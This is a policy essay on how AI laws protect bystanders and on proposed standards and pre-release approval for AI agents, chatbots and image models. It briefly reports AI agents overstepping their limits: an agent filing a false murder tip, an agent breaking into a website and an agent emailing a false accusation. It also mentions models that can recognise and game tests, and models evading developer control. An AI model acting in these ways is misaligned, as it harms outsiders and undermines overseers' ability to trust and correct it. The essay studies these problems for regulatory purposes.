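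The Act's transparency duties have applied since August 2026 despite the other delays, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. For example, businesses that publish deepfakes must generally label them. Labels help viewers, but a woman in a fake sexual video can suffer even if every viewer knows it is fake.

### Bans that reach bystanders

Article 5 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act prohibits AI systems that distort people's behaviour through manipulative techniques or by exploiting weaknesses due to age, disability or social situation. The ban applies whether or not a system is high-risk, and it covers harm to "another person" as well as to the person manipulated. A chatbot that exploited a user's psychosis and led him to attack a relative could break the law, even if its developer intended no harm. But a regulator would have to show that the chatbot exploited the illness, and a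 chatbot that simply agrees with whatever its user says may not meet that test.

The Act also bans companies from building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet or security cameras. This protects people who have never heard of the company, such as the passers-by the two Harvard students identified with smart glasses. Other bans, such as those on social scoring and on predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, protect decision subjects.

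The newest ban took effect on 2 December 2026, after the Grok affair had made the problem impossible to ignore. It covers realistic images, video and audio that show identifiable people's intimate parts or sexual activity without their explicit consent. A company can break it in two ways:

- It supplies an AI system intended to make such material, such as a "nudification" app.
- It supplies a system for other purposes that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical modification, and that lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct reported misuse.

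A similar ban applies to child sexual abuse material. Fines for banned practices can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The main difficulty was how to treat general image models, especially those that anyone can download. AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026), published before the text was final, warns that a ban could reach too far into open-source AI and proposes covering only systems without adequate safeguards. The final text takes a similar approach. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that open-source developers are not exempt from the ban, but that regulators should consider how a developer released a model when judging what the developer could have done about misuse.

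The ban applies to the company behind a nudification app but not to a teenager who uses the app on a classmate, because private users don't count as deployers. The teenager's conduct is a matter for national criminal law. A 2024 directive gives EU countries until June 2027 to make it a crime to create and publish such images where this is likely to cause serious harm.

### Why agents fit the AI Act badly

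The Act's heavier duties depend on a system's intended purpose or on the capabilities of the underlying model, which are estimated mainly from the computing power used to train it. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that neither is a good guide to how dangerous an agent is, because that also depends on the agent's tools, permissions and surroundings. An agent that can read one folder is much less dangerous than the same agent with a company's email account and credit card.

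An agent's purpose can also change from one task to the next. For example, a legal agent that analyses leases might become high-risk when someone uses it in a court case. Even ordinary AI products are hard to classify. In one study, experts couldn't conclusively classify nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

The European Commission tried to narrow this gap in draft guidelines in May 2026. It would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless the developer explicitly excludes high-risk uses in all its materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't be enough if other materials suggested otherwise. This approach could bring many agents under the high-risk rules, including the duty to manage risks to people's health, safety and rights. But a developer that credibly excluded the listed uses, such as hiring and credit, would stay outside those rules, even though its agent could flood as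 many websites as an agent the rules cover.

Responsibility for an agent is also spread across several companies. One may train the model, another may build the agent and a third may run it. The makers of the agent's tools mostly fall outside the Act. Deployers choose the tools and permissions but have comparatively light duties. Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that regulators have enough staff to monitor agents after release. The EU's AI Office had 125 employees in late 2025 and paid senior technical staff $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK AI Security Institute.

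They rate the rules for the most capable general-purpose models more highly. These rules have applied since August 2025. Under an accompanying voluntary code, developers should test these models as parts of agents and keep assessing them after release. The code lists four risks that every such developer must consider: mass-casualty weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. All four can harm outsiders, but the rules cover risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole.

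Their criticism of intended purpose is convincing, but it doesn't rule out product standards for agents. Regulators test the front of a car without asking where its owner plans to drive. The new ban on sexual images is similar because a general image model can violate it whatever its developer intended. Lawmakers could write a similar rule about overloading websites that would apply to both shopping agents and coding agents.

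### American laws that protect users

California's SB 243 regulates companion chatbots, which are designed to meet a user's social needs. Operators must have a procedure for preventing their chatbots from encouraging suicide and for referring at-risk users to crisis services. If an operator knows a user is a child, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours, and the operator must take reasonable steps to keep it from producing sexually explicit images. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

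People other than users can also sue under the law. But none of its duties concern violence against them, so someone attacked by a user would struggle to name a duty the operator had broken.

New York's law also requires a procedure for users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm, and the state can seek up to $15,000 a day from an operator that breaks the law. An earlier New York bill would also have required procedures for users who talk about harming others physically or financially, but the law that passed does not. Detecting such talk means more surveillance of private conversations and more false alarms, but so does detecting suicidal thoughts.

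Texas comes closer to protecting bystanders. Since January 2026 it has prohibited anyone from developing or deploying an AI system with the intent of encouraging a person to harm someone else. Penalties run from $80,000 to $200,000 for a violation that the company can't correct. But requiring intent rules out nearly every realistic case, because companies don't set out to make chatbots that encourage assault.

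People subject to AI-assisted decisions also have some protection. New York City employers that use automated hiring tools must commission a yearly bias audit and notify applicants, or face fines of up to $1,500 per violation.

### American laws that protect outsiders

The Take It Down Act, a federal law signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images, whether real or AI-made, of identifiable people without their consent. The maximum prison sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of children. Since May 2026, platforms that host users' posts have had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission can seek penalties of more than $50,000 per violation.

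The Act helps victims because they don't need to know who made the image or with which product. But they have to find the image first, and by then other people have usually seen it. The Act doesn't cover someone who makes an image and keeps it private, or a company that only supplies the software. Since 2024, Tennessee has gone further by letting people sue anyone who distributes a tool whose main purpose is to copy a person's voice or likeness without permission.

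California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act protect outsiders from far larger harms. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a listed kind of behaviour, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades its developer's control. Large developers must publish a plan for managing these risks and follow it. Both states base the heavier duties partly on the developer's size. This avoids the problem of intended purpose, but Gardhouse and colleagues note that it may miss dangerous agents from smaller companies.

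| | EU rules for the most capable models | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Over 10²⁵ operations, as a presumption | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Yearly revenue | No minimum | Over $500 million for the heavier duties | Over $500 million |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm, under the voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
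| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The shortest European deadline, two days, applies to serious disruption of critical infrastructure, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A $1 million fine in California is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to face it.

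SB 53 requires developers to report a loss of control over a model that injures or kills even one person, although a single injury or death falls short of the law's definition of a catastrophe. The false murder tip in Philadelphia injured nobody, so Anthropic had no duty to report it under SB 53. OpenAI probably had no duty to report its agent's break-in at Hugging Face either. Requiring developers to report smaller incidents would produce many more reports, most of them trivial, but it would also give regulators a chance to notice a pattern before someone gets hurt.

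These state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a federal law that would override many of them but spare rules on child safety. Such a law could leave children who use chatbots with more protection than bystanders.

### Britain's reliance on older laws

Britain has no general AI statute. In *From Turing to Tomorrow*, Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) describe how successive governments told existing regulators to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. In principle this suits bystanders, because a regulator of roads or broadcasting already protects people who didn't buy the product. The government acknowledged in its 2021 strategy that regulators might contradict each other or overlap. Ritchie and colleagues also want the law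 updated for AI agents, which don't belong to any one sector.

The UK Parliament has added specific protections for bystanders. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government must set safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a higher standard than the average driver meets. The principles must also aim to make British roads safer overall, including for pedestrians. The government planned to have the full system operating in the second half of 2027.

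Since February 2026 it has been a crime in England and Wales to create a sexual deepfake of an adult without their consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody publishes it. The American law punishes the person who publishes the image, and the EU's ban applies mainly to the company that supplies the tool. Victims would be best protected by all three kinds of law, because a foreign company can be hard to reach and an anonymous user can be hard to find.

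Singapore has gone further than Britain in writing guidance for agents. Its government published a framework in January 2026 that advises companies to limit an agent's tools and permissions and to require human approval before actions that are hard to undo. Following this advice would have prevented several of the incidents involving agents, but the framework is voluntary.

### What no AI statute covers

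None of the laws in the first table deals directly with the following harms to bystanders, unless the damage is catastrophic or the product happens to fall into a regulated category:

- An agent or crawler overloads someone's website.
- An agent deletes an outsider's files, cancels a stranger's booking or sends a false message.
- A chatbot invents a crime and attributes it to a real person.
- Smart glasses record or identify passers-by.
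- Careless users bury volunteers in worthless AI-written reports.
- AI-generated material gradually makes public information less reliable.

Today's AI laws only partly cover voice-cloning fraud and violence by chatbot users. Labelling rules won't stop a fraudster, and the bans on manipulation will rarely apply to a chatbot that is just too agreeable.

Many lawyers would reply that these gaps don't matter much, because fraud, stalking, defamation and hacking are already illegal whatever tool someone uses. Regulators can also apply older laws to new technology quickly. In 2024 the FCC ruled that a 1991 law on automated phone calls covers AI-generated voices, so callers generally need consent to use them. An investigation by the Dutch privacy regulator led Tesla to stop filming people near its parked cars by default. European privacy law is well suited to protecting bystanders because a company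 has duties to anyone whose personal data it handles, even without a contract. General laws also stay useful longer than rules written for current chatbots.

This reply works best when a person misuses an AI product and the police can find that person. It is weaker for malfunctions, since most serious crimes require intent. American hacking law, for example, generally punishes people who intentionally enter a system without permission. If an agent breaks into a system while comparing prices for a user, the user didn't intend the break-in, and nobody can prosecute the agent. Privacy law protects people's data, so it doesn't help a company whose server has crashed.

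The victim could still sue for carelessness, and since January 2026 California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm on its own. But a lawsuit costs far more than an hour of lost work or a few thousand dollars in bandwidth charges. Until someone sues, a developer also can't learn from general law how many requests an agent may send to a stranger's website.

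## What could a bystander standard for AI products require?

With a safety standard, developers could know in advance how many requests an AI agent may send. Parts of such a standard already exist in internet protocols, private certification schemes and the long-established law of agency, which covers people who act for others.

### A feature or a test?

A *design standard* requires a product to have a particular feature, such as a seat belt, while a *performance standard* requires it to pass a test, such as the pedestrian head test, and lets the maker decide how. Performance standards usually suit products that change quickly. From 1940 to 1983, American cars had to use sealed headlamps in a few standard shapes, so makers couldn't fit the replaceable-bulb lamps that European drivers already had. A rule about how well a lamp lights the road would have allowed both kinds.

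Design standards work better when nobody can measure the result, or when outsiders need every product to do something in the same way. Number plates are useful because every car displays them in a format that witnesses and cameras can read. If each AI developer invented its own way of making agents traceable, few bystanders could use any of them. Required features are also easier to check than results. An inspector can see whether an agent's emails carry a label, but needs thousands of trial runs to find out how often the agent makes things up.

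A standard for agents could include the following requirements:

| Requirement | Kind | Harm it addresses | Cost to users | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell outsiders that they face an agent | Design | People mistake its messages for a person's | Some outsiders will refuse to deal with it | Read the messages it sends in trial tasks |
| Link each action to a responsible party | Design | Victims can't find out whom to hold responsible | Less privacy | Ask the company to trace 100 sample actions |
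| Limit requests and messages | Performance | Overloaded websites and inboxes | Slower results | Count them at a test server |
| Get confirmation before irreversible acts that affect others | Performance | Cancelled bookings, deleted files, false messages | Interruptions | Count unconfirmed acts in staged tasks |
| Provide a contact point for outsiders | Design, with a timed test | Harm that continues because the victim can't stop it | Unfounded complaints may interrupt legitimate work | Inspectors pose as victims |
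| Keep logs for victims | Design | Lost evidence | The company stores more about its users | Request the record of a staged incident months later |

### Whose agent is it?

The EU duty to identify chatbots as AI probably also covers an agent that emails or phones a stranger. But the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that most agents don't disclose by default, to users or anyone else, that they are AI. At least six of the 30 agents reviewed imitate ordinary browser traffic. A label alone also has limited value. With one, the Philadelphia police would have known that software wrote the false murder tip, but not whom to call about it.

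The law on human agents goes further. As Riedl and Desai explain, a seller can hold an agent personally to a contract if the agent hid that they were buying for someone else. If a company gives an employee a title and business cards, outsiders may rely on that appearance of authority, and the company bears the risk that the employee exceeds their instructions. An outsider who loses money because an agent exceeded their authority can sue the agent.

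The threat of a lawsuit makes human agents more careful, but software has no money to lose. A standard could have a similar effect by requiring every AI agent that makes commitments to name a person or company that is responsible for it. Riedl and Desai would also train models to disclose whom they represent, which current training for honesty doesn't cover. They give the example of bots that book restaurant tables to resell them. If nobody turns up, the restaurant has an empty table and may have no one to charge.

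These rules protect people who do business with an agent, so they do less for someone harmed by an agent they never dealt with. Riedl and Desai are also not very worried about accidents in online shopping, because websites check logins and payment details, and banks can reverse mistaken payments. They expect such checks to stop an agent from phoning in a bomb threat too, but an anonymous tip form requires no login or payment.

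*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes a way for agents to sign their web traffic. It is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet. The company running an agent publishes a cryptographic key at a web address. The agent attaches that address to each request, along with a signature that only the holder of the matching private key can produce. The website fetches the published key, checks the signature, and can then count, slow down or block all requests that carry that address. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent already signs its requests.

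This is much weaker than a number plate. A valid signature shows that the sender holds a key published at that address, but not who runs the agent or whether the user authorised the request. Signing is voluntary, and a company with a bad reputation can move to a new address. The signature also doesn't have to cover the contents of a message, so it could prove that an agent used a police tip form without proving what the agent wrote.

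A bystander standard could close these gaps by requiring each signing address to belong to a registered company, and each action to carry a number that the company can match to one run and one account. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends identifiers that distinguish individual copies of an agent, because otherwise nobody can tell which copy acted. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that a log entry naming Claude doesn't mean that Anthropic sent the agent, and that courts can't ask who was careless until someone connects the action to a person. The paper also argues that, other things being equal, makers of AI agents will prefer the agents' actions to be hard to trace. If so, a voluntary scheme will miss many of the agents that matter most.

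Even a compulsory scheme would work poorly for agents that use a person's login. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, warns that logs then can't show whether the agent or the person acted. Agents also delegate work to other agents, and according to *AI Identity* (2026), no technical standard covers delegation from start to finish. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) does suggest a sensible division of labour. Model developers would supply verifiable information about the model, agent builders would create the system that issues credentials, and deployers would keep those credentials up to date.

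### Slowing down and asking first

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes that each agent publish a card with its purpose, a contact address and the amount of traffic to expect. Nearly every field is optional, and the format for the request rate is still undecided. The paper's example gives an average of 10 requests a second, or 864,000 a day, which a large online shop would hardly notice but would be a lot for a volunteer's website.

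Any single limit would therefore be too strict for some websites and too loose for others. It makes more sense to test whether an agent follows each website's instructions. Websites can already reply with the code 429, which means "too many requests", and specify how long to wait. Testers could run an agent on a thousand tasks against replica servers that send this code at different moments, and require the agent to stop within a second and stay away for the stated time. A low default limit would protect small sites that don't use the code. Companies that host agents would also have to cap the total traffic their customers send to any one site, because a thousand agents that each follow the rules can still crash it.

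A standard could require a cap on how many new people an AI agent can email, such as 20 a day unless the user approves more. The agent needs a limit because people who get too much email can't send back an error code, as an overloaded server can. Such a cap would have stopped the agent in *Agents of Chaos* from sending a false accusation to its whole mailing list.

User confirmation is harder to get right. As Shi and DiFranzo argue, asking users to approve every click defeats the point of an agent and teaches them to approve without reading. They would have the agent pause just before an action that is hard to undo and show the user exactly what will change and for whom. Testers could stage a thousand tasks that each include one such action and count how often the agent goes ahead without asking.

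But a careless user may approve the action anyway, and a malicious user certainly will. If an agent is about to take something from a particular outsider, such as a seat on a flight, it could ask that person for approval instead. This would be slow, and impossible if the user has no contact details for them, so it is worth requiring only for serious losses.

### A way to object

Shi and DiFranzo studied 46 research papers and 17 other documents, such as technical manuals and governance frameworks, which they chose for their detail about how agents run. One person did the main coding and marked a safeguard as present only if the document described it explicitly. Thirty of the 63 documents showed effects on outsiders, but these documents rarely described notifying the outsiders, giving them standing to complain or giving them a way to challenge the action. Only six documents clearly placed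 a check before a consequential action, and two described a way to repair the damage. The one document that clearly described a way to challenge an action was a general design framework, which didn't describe a working agent.

A stranger can't do much with a complaints procedure that doesn't specify who will review the complaint or what might happen next. A more lenient coder might still have counted some of the 28 documents that partly described a way to challenge an action.

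Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each action an AI agent takes an identifying number that outsiders can use. A passenger whose booking had changed could quote the number to the company responsible and ask for a review, without needing an account or the user's original instructions. To check that this works, inspectors could pose as victims in 100 staged incidents. In at least 95 of them, the company would have to take no more than an hour to stop its agent from contacting the inspector.

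The right to stop an agent can be abused. A landlord could use it to block a tenant's agent that keeps sending complaints about a broken boiler. The stop should therefore last only until a person has reviewed the case, and it shouldn't block messages that the user has a legal right to send.

Reviews also need logs as evidence. Anthropic took 72 days to discover the false murder tip, so a company that deleted its logs after 30 days would have had no record of it left to examine. Six months seems a reasonable minimum for keeping logs of actions that affect outsiders. AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, already requires detailed logs, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. The American standards agency NIST is exploring logs that trace an action to the agent and then to the person who gave the agent permission, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores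 identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

Such logs are of little use to victims who can't see them, but victims shouldn't see everything. Shi and DiFranzo's proposal would keep the user's other activities private. An outsider would see only the action that involved them, the authority claimed for it, the company responsible and how to get any harm put right.

### Tests for chatbots and image models

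No known feature guarantees that a chatbot will never invent a crime, so the standard for false statements should be a performance standard. A random sample of people would miss much of the danger, so testers should ask the chatbot about plenty of witnesses, crime victims, whistleblowers like Brian Hood, and people who, like Jeffery Battle, are easily confused with a criminal. They should also ask about people with real convictions, because otherwise a chatbot could pass by refusing to discuss anyone, which would inconvenience users who want to check a politician's record.

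A separate test could cover corrections. The tester would report a false statement about a person to the developer, wait a week, then ask the chatbot about that person in 100 different ways. Requiring the chatbot never to repeat the falsehood would be fair, because the developer would know exactly what to prevent.

Testing for sexual images is awkward, because a tester who gets past the safeguards creates the kind of image the standard is meant to prevent. Testers can use photographs of adults who have explicitly consented, and delete the results, but children can't consent. In November 2025 the British government announced a plan to let authorised testers legally check whether models can produce child abuse material.

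A product might pass if testers obtain prohibited output in no more than one of 1,000 attempts, including indirect requests and edits made in several small steps. Testers should also try easy modifications to any model that people can download, since users can often remove a separate filter in minutes. The test also needs harmless requests, such as a swimwear shop's request to edit its own catalogue, to measure how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users.

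### From a false report to a pass mark

Many public bodies let people report crimes, dangerous buildings or neglected children online. A false report wastes officials' time and may bring the police to an innocent person's home. A standard to prevent false reports should cover any AI agent that can submit a form or send an email, even if, like Anthropic's agent, it wasn't designed to file such reports. The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often agents file false reports.

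Some requirements would be design rules. Every report would carry a label, a contact address, an action number and a signature that covers the text. The user would have to approve the final wording, so an agent running unattended couldn't file a report.

For the performance test, a laboratory copies the websites of 200 public bodies and gives the agent 6,300 tasks. In half of them, the user doesn't want to report anything and asks only for a police station's opening hours or a summary of a page that contains a tip form. In the other half, the user wants to file a report but leaves out some facts or admits to making them up. A simulated user approves whatever the agent proposes, since real people often click without reading. The agent fails a task if it files an unrequested report, adds an important detail the user didn't supply, or files a story the user has admitted is false.

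To pass, the agent may fail at most two tasks. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, it would fail 6.3 tasks on average, and its chance of failing no more than two would be

*e*^(−6.3) × (1 + 6.3 + 6.3²/2) ≈ 0.05

A pass therefore shows with about 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 on tasks like these. A shorter test of 3,000 tasks with no failures allowed would give the same assurance. The extra tasks in the longer test mainly make it less likely that a good maker's agent fails by chance. An agent with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would fail the shorter test 26% of the time, compared with 3% for the longer one.

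The agent must also file at least 95% of an additional set of genuine, complete reports. Without this condition, an agent that never filed anything would get a perfect score.

Whether 1 in 1,000 is strict enough depends on how much people use these agents. If agents carry out 100,000 such tasks a day in one country, they could produce up to 100 bad reports daily. At half an hour each, these would take 50 hours of officials' time. If real users catch nine out of ten before approving them, the time falls to five hours. A regulator might still want a lower rate for child-protection services, where a false report can do far more damage. Allowing two failures in 63,000 tasks would cut the limit to 1 in 10,000.

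Public bodies can take precautions themselves. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, recommends that they verify who runs an agent and what its user allowed, ask the user again before anything irreversible, and issue a receipt. If the police also sent receipts to the company running the agent, the company could discover an unintended report within minutes. The police couldn't reject every unsigned report, though, because reports people write themselves are unsigned too.

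After release, public bodies could track how often labelled reports turn out to be false, compared with reports that people write themselves. If agents that pass the test file at least as many false reports as agents that barely fail it, the test needs to change.

### Loyalty, privacy and easy tests

A legally binding standard could require an agent to keep evidence for people who might sue its user, though this may seem disloyal. Riedl and Desai want agents to put their users first, ahead of the company that runs them, except when this would break the law. Breaking a binding standard would fall within that exception, just as forging a buyer's signature falls outside what a human estate agent may do for a client.

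Requiring AI agents to identify themselves could still hurt users if websites misuse the information. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, notes that an agent which compares prices and buys without showing its user any advertisements threatens some companies' business. Those companies could use compulsory identification to block such agents. It would be better to require agents to identify themselves when they send messages, make purchases, submit forms or generate heavy traffic, but not when they read a few public pages.

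Flanagan is more worried about privacy. An agent's activity may reveal that its user is ill or secretly looking for a job, and identifiers shared between websites could let companies connect these facts. Meunier and Major advise that a signing key should represent a company or a role, never an individual. If the agent also used a new number for each action, outsiders would know which company to contact but not who the user was, and the company would reveal the user's name only when the law required it. That may still not satisfy someone reporting a violent gang. They could file the report without an agent, but this is a poor solution for people who rely on an agent because of a disability.

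The industry may also write rules that suit itself. Employees of Cloudflare, Google and Amazon wrote the two drafts on signed traffic and agent cards. Their expertise is valuable, and the IETF lets anyone comment, but a volunteer who runs a small website has less time to take part. Weak rules could do more harm if following them also protects companies in court. Riedl and Desai describe how eBay spent almost $20 million a year on a system against counterfeit goods, which helped it win a lawsuit brought by the jeweller Tiffany. They see this as a good reason for AI companies to adopt best practices. It is also a good reason for a public authority to set the pass marks while industry designs the signature format.

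Finally, a product can pass a test without becoming safer, as Volkswagen's cars did. Regulators can make this harder by keeping the tasks secret and changing them often, which matters more for models that can recognise a test. Inspectors should also time how long an agent takes to stop after a complaint, rather than how quickly the company replies, because a company could answer every complaint within a minute by sending an automatic email while its agent carried on.

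## Should AI products need approval before release?

A bystander standard does little until someone checks which products meet it. Under the standard for false reports, for example, an agent may fail at most two of 6,300 tasks. Bystanders are safer if an authority runs these tasks before release than if it first examines the agent after a complaint, but testing before release also delays agents that would have passed.

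### Three ways to enforce the same standard

Governments can use type approval, self-certification backed by recalls, or *third-party assessment*, in which the maker pays an accredited private company to check the product. For an AI agent, these would work roughly as follows:

| | Type approval | Self-certification with recalls | Third-party assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | An authority runs the tests and grants approval | The developer runs the tests and signs a declaration | A private assessor runs the tests and issues a certificate |
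| Waiting time | Weeks or months, plus any queue | None beyond the developer's own tests | Weeks or months, but new assessors can shorten the queue |
| After release | The developer reports changes, and the authority can withdraw approval | The authority tests samples, investigates complaints and orders recalls | The assessor repeats its checks, and the authority supervises assessors |
| Main costs | Fees, delay and expert public staff | Harm to bystanders before a recall | Assessors' fees and the cost of supervising them |
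| Typical failure | The authority believes what the developer tells it | Nobody acts until people get hurt | The assessor goes easy on a paying customer |

Type approval can protect bystanders from the day a product is released, but only if the authority has accurate information about how the product works. Volkswagen's defeat device got its cars past official emissions tests, and Boeing admitted in 2021 that two employees had deceived the FAA about flight-control software on the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft had crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

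Under self-certification, the maker is often the first to learn of a problem but is reluctant to recall the product. American carmakers must report a safety defect within five working days of deciding that one exists, so a company can avoid reporting by putting off that decision. General Motors recalled cars with a faulty ignition switch in 2014, about a decade after some of its employees had noticed the fault. The company's compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

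Recalls should work better for AI products that run on the developer's servers, because the developer can correct every copy overnight, whereas nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

The best evidence on private assessors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, whose smoke put bystanders at risk. The factories chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In an experiment by the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues, some factories instead got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a common fund and whose readings the researchers sometimes rechecked. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited polluted less. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement by collecting fees from developers and choosing the assessors itself.

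### How governments approve self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are the one AI product that governments already approve partly for the safety of people outside it. The EU has had type approval for fully automated vehicles since 2022, under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. National authorities, or technical services working for them, assess each driving system. Under a small-series scheme described by Europalov, a Norwegian site on EU law, a maker could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of one type a year, which limits how many people a mistaken approval can harm.

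On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for driverless vehicles. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) lists the main duties of manufacturers. They must have an audited safety management system, show that their simulations are credible, test on tracks and real roads, record safety data in the car, and keep monitoring and reporting after the sale.

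Countries can choose how to enforce these requirements. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS* explains that one UN text is a template for national laws, which may use either self-certification or type approval. The other, Regulation No. 185, is for countries that recognise each other's type approvals, and it isn't in force yet. Governments have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, and the regulation will take effect after that unless more than a fifth of them do (United Nations, 2026).

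The new rules set no single number that a car must achieve, unlike the pedestrian head test. Their central requirement is a *safety case*, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. This suits a product that meets widely varying situations, but the result depends on how well the assessor spots weak arguments. Outsiders also can't repeat a safety case in a laboratory, as they could a head test. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the international motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules but called them a beginning rather than "the definitive validation of this technology".

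The UN rules expect a car to drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 uses almost the same phrase. Before the Act, the Scottish Law Commission and its counterpart for England and Wales considered three possible levels:

- safer than the average human driver
- as safe as a competent and careful driver
- as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault

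The middle option is stricter than the average but hard to quantify. A regulator could exclude crashes that involved drink, speeding or phones, but to calculate a rate it would also have to exclude the miles those drivers covered, which nobody records. A proposal for official guidance on the UN rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have each maker explain how it worked out the level and applied it. That is a sensible start, but a maker that defines the careful driver can choose a definition that is easy to match.

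An overall comparison can also hide a bad result for people outside the car. If a self-driving car halved passenger deaths but slightly raised pedestrian deaths, it could still cause fewer deaths overall than a careful human driver. The approval authority should therefore compare results for pedestrians and cyclists separately from those for passengers.

In Britain, a vehicle will need type approval and then a separate authorisation as self-driving. To be authorised, it must be able to travel "safely and legally" without a person in control, where "legally" means with an acceptably low risk of breaking traffic law. The government's consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026) explains that a set of safety principles will guide this decision. The draft contains ten, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*. Regulators may also use the principles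 later, when deciding whether to investigate an incident or punish a company.

The United States doesn't require federal approval for self-driving software in a car that otherwise meets the safety standards. Some states do require approval. California requires separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one and commercial use. Federal regulators mostly act after something goes wrong. In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in about 3,000 robotaxis after some had driven past stopped school buses. It had already tried to fix the problem with an update, which reached the road quickly because it needed no approval, but the school district in Austin counted at least five more violations afterwards.

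### What the Cruise collision taught regulators

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the road, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless robotaxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact and steered towards the kerb to get out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

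California had already approved Cruise's driverless cars for commercial use. When Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles, it estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury might happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about 5 million miles without a driver. At those rates, another 5 million miles of ordinary test driving would have had a 5% to 39% chance of producing even one such collision, so it would probably have missed the problem. A staged test on a closed track, with a dummy under the front of a car, could have caught it cheaply, but only if someone had thought to test for that situation.

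The regulators' powers after release mattered more. The day after the crash, Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles and played a video of it. Cruise's employees didn't mention the dragging, and the department says it saw only the part up to the first stop. Cruise said it had shown the whole video, and a law firm hired by Cruise later reported that a poor internet connection may have interrupted playback. The department learned of the dragging from another agency. On 24 October, the department suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, and Cruise soon stopped driverless operations across the country.

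Fines were a minor part of the consequences for Cruise. It paid a little over $2.1 million to state and federal authorities, including $500,000 after admitting it had filed a false report. General Motors had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise before it stopped funding the robotaxis in December 2024. A regulator's power to suspend a permit within weeks threatens a company of that size much more than those fines did.

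The suspension also depended on evidence that Cruise controlled. The UN rules address this by requiring a data recorder in every car. CLEPA, the European suppliers' association, warns in *Shaping the standard* (2026) that storing too much data would raise costs and complicate the vehicles. That may be true of routine driving, but data from the seconds around a collision takes up little space. Britain's Act makes it a crime to withhold safety information or give false information, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result.

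### What carries over to general-purpose models and agents?

An authority could test a general-purpose model for years and still miss a use that harms someone, because the model isn't limited to a particular task or setting. A self-driving car is easier to test because it is built for one task, and its maker must state the roads and conditions in which it can drive.

Approval could instead cover particular actions, such as sending messages to strangers, submitting forms to public bodies or moving money. An agent not approved to submit forms could still write poems and summarise reports. This approach would not cover harms that come from conversation alone, because requiring approval for conversation would mean requiring it for every chatbot.

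A second difficulty is that AI products are often updated after release, a problem regulators already face with medical devices. The Regulatory Review's *Bridging the AI Regulatory Gap Through Product Liability* summarises work by Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, on the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency has traditionally required makers of high-risk devices to prove safety before sale. If every change to an AI device needed a new application, a product that learns continuously would always be awaiting approval. The FDA is therefore moving towards more flexible rules and closer monitoring after release. It already lets makers include a plan for changes, and for testing them, in the original application, and changes within that plan need no new approval.

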